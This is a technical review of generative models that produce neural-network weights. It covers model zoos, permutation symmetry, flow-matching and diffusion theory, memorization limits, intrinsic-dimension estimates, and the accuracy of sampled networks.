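# Generative Models of Neural-Network Weights: What They Learn and What They Reveal About Trained Models

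## Trained weights as data, and the models that learn to generate them

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn inputs into outputs. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many small steps until the network performs a task well, such as recognizing handwritten digits or predicting the next word of a text. Most people who train networks use the weights without examining them. Researchers in weight-space learning, a branch of machine learning, collect many trained networks and study their weights as data, much as others study a collection of photographs.

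Some of that work uses generative models, which train on many examples of something, such as pictures or text, and produce new ones. A weight generator is a generative model that learns from trained networks. It outputs a new list of weights that anyone can load into a network and run without further training. If this works well, it saves computing time. A generator that has captured how trained weights vary might also teach us something about trained networks in general. However, a generator may instead only store or blend the networks in its training set.

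### Networks as points, collections as datasets

A researcher can treat a network as data by flattening it, which means writing out its weights layer by layer in a fixed order to form one long vector w. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) did this for small image classifiers. Each classifier had three convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters over the picture) with 16 filters apiece, followed by one fully connected layer. The four layers hold 160, 2,320, 2,320 and 170 numbers, so each network is a point in a space of 4,970 dimensions. The whole collection, called the Small CNN Zoo, contains about 120,000 such points. A saved copy of a network's weights is called a checkpoint, and a collection of trained networks used as a dataset is called a model zoo.

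*A Night at the LLM Zoo* (Biggs, Soro and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to language models with up to 355 million weights. *Position* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) counts more than a million public checkpoints on the Hugging Face Hub, a website where people share models, but these are hard to use as a dataset. Biggs and colleagues point out that public checkpoints differ in architecture, size, starting point, data and training method all at once, and that the documentation often covers only part of this. If two checkpoints are far apart in weight space, nobody can tell which difference is responsible. Much of the research therefore relies on zoos that researchers trained for the purpose.

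Such a zoo is a sample from a weight distribution, p(w). Unterthiner and colleagues write training as a function, w = A(S, λ), where w is the trained weights, S is the training data, and λ is the hyperparameters, the settings a person chooses beforehand (such as the learning rate and type of optimizer). The function is random because a seed determines the initial weights and the order in which the training examples arrive. The weight distribution is the probability distribution of w when S and λ are fixed and only the seed varies.

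The distribution of trained weights, p(w), depends on the training recipe, so a generator can only learn the distribution for a particular recipe or mixture of recipes. The Small CNN Zoo also varies the hyperparameters, with about 30,000 settings for each of four image datasets and one seed per setting, so it samples a mixture of many distributions, one per setting. Wang and colleagues write the dependence explicitly as p(W | A, C, R), the distribution of weights W given an architecture A, a task or user condition C and a training recipe R.

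### Three kinds of zoo

The most direct way to sample p(w) is to train from scratch many times. *Hyper-Representations as Generative Models* (Schürholt et al., 2022) used zoos of 1,000 image classifiers each. The classifiers in a zoo share an architecture and hyperparameters and differ only in the seed, so each is an independent draw. This method takes a lot of compute, and the networks tend to be small. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (Piven et al., 2026) collected as many as 100,000 independently trained networks, but these were small classifiers and predictors for images and tabular data.

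A zoo can also be built with less compute by training one network and saving many checkpoints. The weight generator p-diff learned from a zoo of this kind. According to *Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025), an image classifier was trained until it converged, then for one more epoch (one pass through the data), during which 300 checkpoints were saved at consecutive steps. Because these checkpoints differ by only a few small updates, they amount to a single draw from p(w) with small variations around it.

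Some zoos combine many training runs with many checkpoints from each run. For *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints*, Peebles, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022) assembled 23 million checkpoints from a little over 100,000 training runs, with 200 checkpoints from each, so the dataset has far fewer independent samples than checkpoints.

In the remaining kind of zoo, all the networks descend from one shared base model. Biggs and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model for the first 85% of its training steps, copied it 100 times, and trained each copy for the remaining 15% on its own mixture of web text, books, mathematics, code and French. They did this at three model sizes, for 300 models in total. The models in each zoo are samples from the distribution of weights given that zoo's base model, and a different base model would have produced a different distribution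 in another part of weight space.

The most common descendants of a shared base are LoRA adapters. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each weight matrix W_0 of a large pretrained model and learning only a small correction to it:

W = W_0 + BA

The update to W_0 is the product BA. If W_0 has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so BA does too, and training begins exactly at the base model. A square matrix with d = 12,288, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 update to it has 98,304. Hu and colleagues put an entire adapter for GPT-3 at 35 megabytes, against 350 gigabytes for the model.

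Adapters suit weight generation well: each is a short vector, and by 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, more than 22,000 existed for the LLaMA family of models alone. But an adapter is a displacement from one particular base, so a distribution over adapters describes the neighborhood of W_0 and says nothing direct about how pretrained models vary. (Nor is the pair B, A unique. For any invertible r × r matrix M, the pair BM and M⁻¹A gives the same update.)

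The kind of zoo affects how to interpret results. A common test for copying measures the distance from a generated network to its nearest training network. In zoos built from separate runs, Zeng and colleagues found that the training networks lie far apart, so a generated network very close to one of them looks like a copy. For p-diff, the training checkpoints are closer to one another than the generated ones are to any of them. This is weak evidence of novelty, because 300 consecutive checkpoints would be nearly identical anyway.

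Zeng and colleagues note that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one base model tends to improve accuracy. If two networks were trained independently, however, averaging their weights usually produces a network that performs much worse than either.

### Reordered neurons

Write relu(u) for the function that returns u when u is positive and zero otherwise, and consider

f(x) = relu(2x) + relu(−x)

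This network has two hidden neurons. One multiplies the input by 2 and the other by −1. The output adds their results with a weight of 1 each, so the weight vector is (2, −1, 1, 1). At x = 1 the neurons give 2 and 0, so f(1) = 2. At x = −1 they give 0 and 1, so f(−1) = 1.

Listing the neurons in the other order changes the weight vector to (−1, 2, 1, 1), a different point in weight space, but the function stays the same because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The average of the two vectors is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1), which represents relu(0.5x) + relu(0.5x). This network gives 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, whereas the original function gives 2 and 1.

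This property is called permutation symmetry, and it holds for any hidden layer. Let the layer compute V relu(Wx + b), where W and b hold the neurons' incoming weights and biases, and V holds their outgoing weights. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replacing W by PW, b by Pb and V by VPᵀ gives a layer that computes VPᵀ relu(P(Wx + b)). Since relu acts on each entry separately, this equals VPᵀP relu(Wx + b), and PᵀP is the identity matrix, so the output is unchanged. A layer of 16 filters has 16! orderings, about 21 trillion. With three such layers, every network in the Small CNN Zoo has on the order of 10⁴⁰ weight vectors that compute the same function.

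Raw distance in weight space is therefore a poor guide to how similar two networks are. *Classifying the Classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) warned that two networks trained with the same recipe may well lie farther apart than two trained with different recipes. Piven and colleagues prove that p(w) also has this symmetry. It gives every reordering of the neurons the same probability if the initial weights favor no ordering and the optimizer treats all neurons alike. The usual initialization schemes and standard optimizers meet these conditions. For example, a training run is exactly as likely to end at (2, −1, 1, 1) as at (−1, 2, 1, 1). A zoo of 1,000 networks contains only a tiny fraction of these equivalent reorderings.

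Researchers have two main remedies. One is alignment, or re-basin, which reorders the neurons of the networks in a zoo so that their weights match as closely as possible, position by position. The other is an equivariant generator, which reorders its output to match any reordering of the neurons in its input. Zoos with a shared base largely avoid the problem because every network inherits the base's neuron order. Biggs and colleagues skipped alignment for that reason.

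### How the generators work

Weight generators borrow their machinery from image generation. Three components recur, sometimes in combination.

An autoencoder has an encoder g that compresses a weight vector w into a short code, the latent z = g(w), and a decoder h that maps the code back to weights, ŵ = h(z). Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error ‖ŵ − w‖² over the zoo. To get a new network, one picks a new z near the codes of good networks and decodes it.

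A small error in the weights can cause a large error in the network's output. Schürholt and colleagues found that plain squared error neglected layers with small-magnitude weights, and the decoded networks performed no better than chance. Dividing each layer's error by that layer's variance improved the networks markedly.

The simplest compression is linear. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes each network as the zoo's average plus a combination of a few fixed directions. Biggs and colleagues used it to reduce each of their GPT-2 models to 50 numbers. This is a smaller reduction than it appears, because 100 points span at most 99 directions around their average, however many million weights each one has. PCA also limits what a generator can produce, because any 50 numbers decode to a weighted combination of the zoo's own members, with multipliers that sum to one and may be negative.

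Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Take a training vector w, draw a vector ε of random Gaussian noise of the same length, and mix them:

w_noisy = √α · w + √(1 − α) · ε

The result is almost clean when α is near 1 and almost pure noise when α is near 0. A network D receives w_noisy and the noise level, and training minimizes the squared error between its output and the clean w. Many image models predict the noise instead, but Peebles and colleagues found that predicting the clean weights worked better for their model. Sampling starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the clean vector, and the sampler uses that estimate to move to a slightly less noisy mixture, until no noise remains. When the data are latents rather than raw weights, the method is called latent diffusion.

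Flow matching reaches the same end with simpler formulas. Draw a noise vector w_0, a trained network w_1 from the zoo, and a time t between 0 and 1, and place a point on the straight line between them:

w_t = (1 − t) w_0 + t w_1

As t runs from 0 to 1 this point travels from noise to network at the constant velocity w_1 − w_0. A neural network v, the velocity field, learns to predict that velocity from the point and the time alone, by minimizing

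L = E ‖v(w_t, t) − (w_1 − w_0)‖²

where E is the average over all the random draws. Take a "network" with a single weight. If the noise is −1, the trained value is 3 and t = 0.25, then the point sits at 0 and the target velocity is 4. To sample, one draws fresh noise and follows the field in small steps, adding v(w, t) times the step length each time, until t = 1. Either method can also take a condition as an extra input (a task label, or a mixture of training data) and then samples from the weight distribution for that condition.

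But v receives only w_t, and the paths of many noise–network pairs pass through or near the same point. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the mean of the targets, so the best field at a point w is the average velocity of all the pairs that could have produced it, E[w_1 − w_0 | w_t = w]. For a finite zoo, this average has an exact formula, which is directly relevant to copying.

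Suppose that the zoo for the toy network holds the two orderings (2, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 2, 1, 1) in equal numbers. At t = 0 the point is pure noise and carries no information about which ordering it will reach, so the best velocity points toward their mean, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1), which is the broken network. As t grows, the position begins to favor one ordering, and the velocity turns toward it. A velocity network too coarse to capture this change would leave its samples near the mean. With 10⁴⁰ orderings instead of two, the network has to learn far more of these changes in direction.

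### From hypernetworks to checkpoint generators

The idea of one network producing another's weights dates back at least to 1992, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed "fast weights", in which one network outputs context-dependent weight changes for a second. HyperNEAT, in 2009, evolved a small network that sets the weights of a larger one. Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, trained the two networks together by gradient descent and called the weight-producing one a hypernetwork, the term still used. In one test, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters turned a code of four numbers into a layer of 12,544 weights for a digit classifier. The classifier reached 99.24% accuracy, compared with 99.28% for ordinary training.

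In *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish hypernetworks from generative models of weights by the source of the training signal. A hypernetwork learns from the target network's task loss, which is backpropagated through the target network, whereas a generative model of weights learns from a zoo of trained networks. *Generating Neural Networks with Neural Networks* (2018) brought the two ideas closer by explicitly comparing hypernetworks to image generators, on the grounds that networks and images are both structured arrays of numbers, and by aiming for a hypernetwork whose outputs would differ substantially from one another.

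Around 2020, researchers began using large zoos as datasets, at first for prediction. Unterthiner and colleagues summarized each layer's weights and biases by their mean, variance and five percentiles. From these 56 numbers they predicted the accuracy of held-out networks with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.98. Eilertsen and colleagues collected 320,000 snapshots from 16,000 networks and trained classifiers that could recover training settings, such as the dataset or the optimizer, from the weights.

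Generators trained on checkpoints followed in 2022. Schürholt and colleagues sampled new networks from the latent space of an autoencoder that earlier work had used to predict properties of networks. Peebles and colleagues trained G.pt, a diffusion model that takes a network's current weights and a desired loss and outputs updated weights intended to reach that loss.

Work since then has tried other generative models and larger networks. P-diff used latent diffusion, and *DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) applied flow matching to complete weight vectors. Most generators for language models still produce adapters, but Biggs and colleagues generated every weight of their GPT-2 models.

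### What "learning the distribution" might mean

Researchers often say that a generator has learned the distribution of trained weights, or something close to it. This can mean any of four claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that sampled networks work, meaning that they perform about as well on test data as trained ones. This is easy to check but establishes little, since a program that returned a random checkpoint from its training set would also pass.

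A stronger claim is that the sampled networks are new. Adding random noise to a good checkpoint is enough to make a network that no training run ever produced, but it is harder to make one that is both new and good. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared the accuracy of generated networks with that of noisy copies and averages of training checkpoints at the same degree of novelty. For classifiers, they measured novelty by error overlap, the number of test items that two networks both get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. A low overlap with every training network means that the new one makes different mistakes. Wang and colleagues are much more optimistic about the field, but they similarly count a generator as novel only if it beats aligned interpolation and model averaging at a comparable distance from the training networks.

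Some researchers claim instead that moving a network along certain directions in the learned space changes a particular trait in a predictable way. This could be true even if the generator's random samples are all near copies of its training networks, so a lack of novelty does not refute it. The claim needs its own control, which is to subtract the average weights of networks without the trait from the average weights of networks with it. That difference may steer a model just as well without a generative model.

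The most ambitious claim for weight generators is that we can learn something about trained networks from them that we cannot learn from simpler tools. Wang and colleagues come close to this claim when they argue that weight generation succeeds because high-performing networks occupy low-dimensional, highly structured regions of weight space. But a generator that copied its zoo would succeed just as well, so their inference is only as strong as the evidence that the generated weights are new. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that a generator may learn a compressed description of its zoo instead of a reusable distribution.

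Simpler tools also set a high standard here. The 56 statistics of Unterthiner and colleagues predict accuracy almost perfectly within their zoo. Biggs and colleagues found that the mixture of training data accounts for more than 85% of the variance among models trained repeatedly on the same mixtures. This is one of their clearest findings about trained networks, and they got it from an ordinary analysis of variance on the weights, without using their generator.

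## What theory says about the distribution of trained weights

We can prove some facts about p(w), the distribution of weights that a training recipe produces, without training a generator. We can also prove that a generator that fitted its zoo of trained models perfectly would only reproduce those models. Any new weights would have to come from the generator's errors or from assumptions that its designers built in.

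### Why training preserves the reordering symmetry

Let T(w_init) be the weights at which training ends when it starts from w_init, and let P reorder the hidden neurons of a weight vector. For ordinary training,

T(P w_init) = P T(w_init)

Reordering the starting neurons reorders the final ones in the same way and changes nothing else. Since the loss does not depend on the order of the neurons, the gradient at a reordered point is the reordered gradient, and every update preserves the reordering. Piven and colleagues illustrate this with the loss w_1² + w_2², whose gradient is (2, 4) at (1, 2) and (4, 2) at (2, 1).

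The symmetry of p(w) follows in one line. For any set A of weight vectors,

Pr(T(w_init) ∈ PA) = Pr(T(P⁻¹ w_init) ∈ A) = Pr(T(w_init) ∈ A)

The first equality uses the property of training above. The second holds if all orderings of the initial weights are equally likely.

Stochastic gradient descent and Adam, the two most common optimizers, meet the condition on training if the loss on each batch and the stopping rule do not depend on neuron order, the optimizer's running averages start at zero, and interchangeable neurons share the same settings. Anything tied to a neuron's position can break the result, such as a fixed dropout mask, which switches off the same neurons throughout training. A zoo can mix several training recipes if each one meets the condition. A zoo of models all derived from one base model does not qualify, because they share its neuron order.

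Piven and colleagues then carry the symmetry over to flow matching. If both the noise and p(w) favor no ordering, and the generator draws them independently, the best velocity field u satisfies

u(Pw, t) = P u(w, t)

To see why, take any pair of a noise vector and a trained network whose path passes through w. Reordering both gives an equally likely pair whose path passes through Pw at the reordered velocity. The average velocity over all pairs at Pw is therefore the reordered average at w. This is the argument for an equivariant generator, which restricts the search to fields with the symmetry that the ideal field is known to have.

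The zoo need not have the symmetry, because it contains only one ordering of each network. Nothing in such a zoo would lead a generator without built-in symmetry to produce the other orderings. *Rao-Blackwell Gradient Estimators for Equivariant Denoising Diffusion* (2025) includes a corresponding proof for diffusion models that the exact minimizer on unsymmetrized data need not be equivariant.

### What a perfect fit returns

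The best velocity field for a finite zoo has an exact formula. On the straight path w_t = (1 − t) w_0 + t w_1, subtracting w_t from w_1 leaves (1 − t)(w_1 − w_0). The target velocity w_1 − w_0 therefore equals (w_1 − w_t)/(1 − t). Averaging over every pair that could have produced the point w_t gives

u(w_t, t) = (E[w_1 | w_t] − w_t) / (1 − t)

The only unknown is E[w_1 | w_t], the average trained network given the current noisy point. Call the checkpoints in the zoo c_1, …, c_n. If the path leads to c_i, then w_t is Gaussian with mean t c_i and standard deviation 1 − t in every direction. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it leads to c_i is

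λ_i = exp(−‖w_t − t c_i‖² / (2(1 − t)²)) / (the sum of the same expression over all checkpoints)

and E[w_1 | w_t] is the average of the checkpoints weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose each network has a single weight and the zoo holds two networks, −1 and 3. At t = 0.25, a training path passing through 0 ends at −1 with probability 0.61 and at 3 with probability 0.39. The expected endpoint is 0.56, so the velocity there is 0.56/0.75, or 0.75. At t = 0.9, a training path passing through 0 almost certainly ends at −1, and the velocity is −10. A sampling path that starts at exactly 0 stays midway between the paths leading to −1 and 3 and arrives at 1, the average of the two weights. Sampling paths cannot cross, so noise below 0 ends at −1 and noise above 0 ends at 3. The noise is exactly 0 with probability zero, so the sampler outputs −1 half the time and 3 the other half.

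The same happens with any number of weights. As t approaches 1, the term (1 − t)² in the exponent shrinks, so nearly all the probability falls on one checkpoint, and the division by 1 − t drives the point onto it. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, call this a paradox because real flow-matching models produce new images. They traced the new images to the network's failure to fit the exact field. A network of fixed size, trained on 10 images, matched the field closely and copied its training images. With 500 to 3,000 images it still copied, although its outputs scored better on a standard measure of quality. Beyond about 3,000, the outputs moved away from the training set.

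Bertrand and colleagues also found when this happens by following the exact field up to some time and the learned field from then on. Switching at t = 0.2 gave images as novel as the learned model's own, while switching at t = 0.4 or later gave almost the same image as following the exact field to the end, so the errors that matter occur early. The exact field starts to point toward a single training example sooner as the dimension grows. For color images with 3,072 numbers each, it largely did so before t = 0.2. Networks with thousands of weights are vectors of similar length or longer, so a weight generator probably has just as little time to depart from its zoo.

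*A Theoretical Analysis of Memory and Overfitting Phenomena in Stochastic Interpolation Models* (Li, Lin and Yu, 2026) bounds the distance from a generated sample to the nearest training example. For one common noise schedule, part of the bound scales with the square root of the sampler's step size and the rest with the square root of the accumulated fitting error. A well-trained generator that samples in small steps therefore stays close to the networks in its zoo. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so it is loose for long weight vectors. It doesn't show whether a sample that strays from the zoo still works, and most changes to a good network's weights make it worse.

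### What built-in assumptions add

Equivariance only slightly changes what a perfectly fitted model can output. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived the best equivariant model for a finite dataset. It is identical to the best unrestricted model for that dataset expanded to include every symmetric version of every example. An exactly fitted shift-equivariant image model can therefore output any shifted copy of a training image, but nothing else.

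The same result applied to neuron order means that an exactly fitted equivariant weight generator returns reordered copies of its checkpoints. If the zoo held only the toy network (2, −1, 1, 1), an ordinary generator would always return it, while an equivariant one would return (2, −1, 1, 1) or (−1, 2, 1, 1) with equal probability. These two weight vectors define the same function, so a test for copying has to align the networks before measuring the distance between them, or it would miss the reordered copy.

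Aligning checkpoints before training, however, makes no difference to an equivariant generator. Piven and colleagues prove that reordering the neurons in each checkpoint in the zoo, by any rule, leaves the expected loss unchanged. A reordered checkpoint paired with some noise vector gives the same loss as the original checkpoint paired with the noise after the inverse reordering, and both noise vectors are equally likely.

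New functions must therefore come from some other limit. For images, Kamb and Ganguli identify this limit as locality. Small convolutional models compute the change to each pixel from only the pixels around it, so different parts of a picture can move toward different training images, producing a mosaic of patches. Their formula for this process contains no trained network, yet it predicts the individual outputs of trained convolutional models with a median r² of about 0.95.

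Nothing obvious plays this role for weights. Wang and colleagues point out that weights do not lie on a natural grid, so the nearest thing to locality is belonging to the same neuron or filter. A patch of sky from one photograph often fits next to a patch of trees from another, but a layer from one network usually does not work with the next layer of an independently trained one, because each layer's weights depend on the features the previous layer computes. Piven and colleagues' generator is not restricted to local information either. Its digit-classifier version passes information through the network eight times and keeps a global summary, so the velocity of each weight can depend on all the others. They report samples about as far from the zoo as its members are from one another. If the samples are that novel, the novelty comes from more general limits, such as the generator's finite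 size, the smoothness of what it can learn, or the length of its training.

*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) calculates how much restriction is enough for a model to generalize. In this analysis, each part of a model receives a restricted, noisy view of the data point it is reconstructing. The model copies its training data when that view carries more information about the data than the natural logarithm of the number of training examples, and generalizes when it carries less. For a zoo of 10,000 networks, the threshold is 9.2 nats, or about 13 bits, which is little for a view of thousands of weights. Without restriction, a model that fits perfectly needs a dataset exponentially large in the dimension of the data to generalize.

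### The argument from geometry

Wang and colleagues are more hopeful because they think good networks occupy structured, low-dimensional regions of weight space. They draw on four bodies of research, which support this claim to different degrees.

Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks usually produces a poor network, but researchers have found curved paths between such networks along which the loss stays low. This property is called mode connectivity, and they have proved that it holds for sufficiently wide networks. Trained networks are therefore not isolated points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that all good networks form a single surface, and that knowing a path exists does not provide a way to sample from it. A path can also consist of good networks that training would almost never reach, and such a path has almost no probability under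 p(w), the distribution a generator is supposed to learn.

A 2022 conjecture holds that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent all lie in one low-loss basin once alignment puts their neurons in matching order. The alignment method Git Re-Basin gave examples in which the straight line between two aligned networks had no loss barrier. This implies that much of the apparent spread in a zoo comes from neuron order. But a basin can be very wide. In a zoo of 10,000 digit classifiers that Piven and colleagues trained, the cosine similarity between a network and its closest match among the others averages 0.56 after alignment, where 1 would mean the same direction. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity are separated by 0.94 times their length. The matching is approximate, so the true similarity may be somewhat higher, but these networks do not form a tight cluster.

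Flatness is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the argument that good networks lie on a low-dimensional surface. Around a trained network, the loss curves sharply in only a few directions, and moving along the others barely affects performance. Wang and colleagues count this, along with successful training inside small subspaces, as evidence for such a surface. Taken alone, flatness suggests the opposite, because if a network can move in most directions and stay good, the set of good networks extends in most directions and so has a high dimension.

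Subspace training has the same implication. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) introduced a test that restricts training to a random d-dimensional slice of weight space and increases d until good networks first appear. They can appear when d is small. In D dimensions, a random slice of dimension d generally meets a set of dimension s only if d + s is at least D. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line generally hits a plane but misses a curve. Finding solutions in a small slice therefore suggests that the set of solutions has very high dimension. Part of the reason is that relu networks have a continuous symmetry as well as the reordering one. The toy network computes the same function at (2a, −1, 1/a, 1) for every positive a.

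Wang and colleagues also cite findings that training explores only a tiny subspace, whatever the starting point, though they acknowledge a dispute about whether a single dominant subspace exists. One of the cited papers, *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), describes networks by their predictions rather than their weights. It finds a low-dimensional surface in a 450,000-dimensional prediction space, where two networks can be close even if their weights are far apart. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the surface to the task, which may have a simple structure that any network learning it will follow. This would explain why different networks behave alike, but it does not make their weights easier to generate.

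The remaining evidence concerns the bias of the optimizer. In simplified networks, gradient descent with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) provably tends toward weight matrices of low rank, and on classification problems it favors solutions with small weights. Wang and colleagues conclude that p(w) is far from uniform over the set of good networks, but note that the theory for realistic networks is incomplete. *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (2025) fitted simple Gaussian models with the reordering symmetry to collections of weight matrices from digit classifiers. The models described the matrices well at initialization and poorly after training. This is good evidence that p(w) has a structure worth learning, but it doesn't show how many dimensions that structure has.

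### Estimating the dimension

For a generator, the relevant dimension is that of p(w), the number of coordinates needed to locate a trained network among those the training recipe produces. Zeng and colleagues estimated this dimension for the model zoos of Schürholt and colleagues, and also estimated the dimension of the images used to train those classifiers. They kept only the final checkpoint of each run so that the networks would be independent draws.

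Their estimator relies on how crowded a point's surroundings are. If data fill d dimensions evenly, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows like r to the power d. In one dimension the neighbors are spread out, and in many dimensions they all lie at nearly the same distance. Let T_j be the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbor. In evenly spread data, log(T_k/T_j) for the k − 1 nearer neighbors averages 1/d. The estimator computes that average over all points and inverts it:

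d̂ = [average over points x and over j < k of log(T_k(x) / T_j(x))]⁻¹

With k = 3, a point whose neighbors lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 gives an estimate of 1.3, while distances of 1, 1.02 and 1.03 give an estimate of 51. Zeng and colleagues reported the following estimates for different values of k.

| Data | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST images | 7 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
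| MNIST classifiers | 56 | 79 | 86 | 85 |
| SVHN images | 8 | 13 | 16 | 17 |
| SVHN classifiers | 58 | 81 | 84 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 12 | 19 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | 62 | 89 | 99 | 100 |
| STL-10 images | 11 | 17 | 19 | 19 |
| STL-10 classifiers | 139 | 201 | 206 | 222 |

With 20 neighbors, the estimated dimension is about 100 for the CIFAR-10 classifiers and 24 for the images. Wang and colleagues are right that the estimates for networks are far below the number of weights. The SVHN classifiers, for example, have roughly 2,450 weights each and an estimated dimension of at most 84. But the networks have a higher estimate than the images in every row, and images are the usual example of high-dimensional data that generative models handle well.

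The exact estimates are not very reliable. If the data met the estimator's assumptions, the choice of k would hardly matter, yet the CIFAR-10 estimate for classifiers rises from 62 to 100 between k = 3 and k = 20, and the SVHN estimate halves between k = 10 and k = 20. The formula assumes that the points around each network are spread evenly over a flat region. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) explains that this assumption becomes less accurate as the neighborhood grows, so the bias tends to increase with k. Independently trained networks may also have no near neighbors. Among 300 image classifiers that Zeng and colleagues trained from scratch, the average distance between two networks was 46.1, and the average distance from a network to its nearest neighbor was 43.1.

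The estimator also underestimates dimension. When Schulte and Rügamer (2026) tested it in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* on 5,000 points drawn evenly from balls of known dimension, the shortfall grew drastically with the true dimension, at k = 20 and at other settings. Tosti Guerra, Napoletano and Zaccaria (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Neural Network Ensembles*, found the same with four estimators on sets of 100 random vectors. Researchers usually read such estimates as lower bounds, so the true dimension for the CIFAR-10 classifiers could be well above 100.

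A bias that grows with dimension would shrink the estimated gap between networks and images, which suggests that the real gap is wider. But Schulte and Rügamer also show that comparisons between estimates can mislead. Nearly all neural networks stretch distances by no more than some fixed factor, so they cannot raise the dimension of the data passing through them. Yet in almost all studies, the estimates rise through the early layers before they fall in later ones. Zeng and colleagues' figures contain a similar rise. After an autoencoder compressed the CIFAR-10 images, their estimated dimension at k = 20 rose from 24 to 44, while that of the classifiers fell from 100 to 80. The estimate for the networks is still higher, but by a factor of less than two instead of more than four.

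The distribution can also have a high dimension without the networks differing in interesting ways. A weight attached to a pixel that is black in every training image receives no gradient, so without weight decay it keeps its random starting value. Such a weight adds a dimension to p(w) without affecting what the network does. Tosti Guerra and colleagues trained sets of clothing-image classifiers, varying one source of randomness at a time. Random initialization increased the dimension of the set most, followed by distorting the training images, dropout and the order of the data. A zoo whose networks share a starting point is therefore likely to have a lower dimension than one whose networks start from different random weights, and so to be easier to model.

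A rough calculation based on Hunt and colleagues' threshold shows why the difference might matter. Suppose the data have independent Gaussian variation in d directions and the noise is as strong as the signal. Each direction then carries half a bit of information, so a model that sees the whole vector needs more than 2^(d/2) training examples to avoid copying at that noise level. For d = 24 that is 4,096 examples, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. For d = 100 it is about 10¹⁵, far more networks than anyone will train. Neither images nor weights are this simple, and real models do not fit their data perfectly. Zeng and colleagues, who found that several weight generators returned near copies of their training networks, say it is unclear whether the higher dimension of weights is the cause.

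## How well sampled networks perform

A generator that fitted its zoo perfectly would only return the networks it was trained on, so only experiments can show whether real generators do more. The researchers who built the first generators mostly tested them by sampling new weights, loading them into a network and comparing its accuracy, without further training, with that of ordinarily trained networks.

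High accuracy is hard for a sampled network to reach because its layers must work together. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Parameter Generation*, trained two copies of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The copies reached 90.4% and 89.6% accuracy, but a hybrid made by exchanging half of their layers reached only 45.8%. Random weights give about 10%. Whether high accuracy is evidence of anything more than compatible layers depends on which networks the generator learned from and how many of the weights it had to produce.

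### Compressing independently trained networks

Hyper-Representations (2022), one of the earliest generators, learned from a demanding kind of zoo, a set of 1,000 independently trained classifiers. Schürholt and colleagues built one such zoo for each of four image datasets, which were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (both photographs of objects). Each classifier has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and those for MNIST and SVHN have about 2,500 weights. The generator trained on the weights that 70% of the classifiers had after 21 to 25 epochs of a 50-epoch run.

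The generator is an autoencoder built from transformers. The encoder reads a network as a sequence of neurons and compresses it into one code z, whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Training minimizes

L = β L_rec + (1 − β) L_c

where L_rec is the reconstruction error, rescaled layer by layer as described earlier, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The contrastive loss L_c pulls together the codes of two altered versions of the same network, made by reordering its neurons or erasing some of its weights.

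An autoencoder does not specify which codes to decode. Schürholt and colleagues took the codes of the best 30% of the training networks and fitted a kernel density estimate, a smoothed histogram, to each coordinate j separately:

p(z_j) = (1 / Mh) · Σ_i K((z_j − z_ij) / h)

Here z_ij is coordinate j of network i's code, M is the number of codes, K is the standard normal density and h sets the amount of smoothing. Sampling coordinate j means picking a network at random, taking coordinate j of its code and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation h. The sampler draws each coordinate separately, so a new code may take its first entry from one network and its second from another. It therefore mixes networks from the zoo by design, but in the compressed space rather than among the weights themselves.

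The table gives average test accuracies in percent. The "trained" columns are for networks that started from random weights.

| Dataset | Sampled | Sampled, then 1 epoch | Sampled, then 25 epochs | Trained 25 epochs | Trained 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 68.6 | 83.7 | 93.0 | 83.3 | 91.1 |
| SVHN | 51.5 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 66.7 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.9 | 44.0 | 48.6 | 46.1 | 48.7 |
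| STL-10 | 19.7 | 25.9 | 38.1 | 35.0 | 39.0 |

Sampled networks perform much better than chance but clearly worse than trained networks. Part of the gap comes from the autoencoder. Zeng and colleagues found that it cannot accurately reconstruct even its own training networks, and that passing a network through it lowers the network's accuracy. Treating the coordinates as independent may also reduce performance, because it discards any relationship between them.

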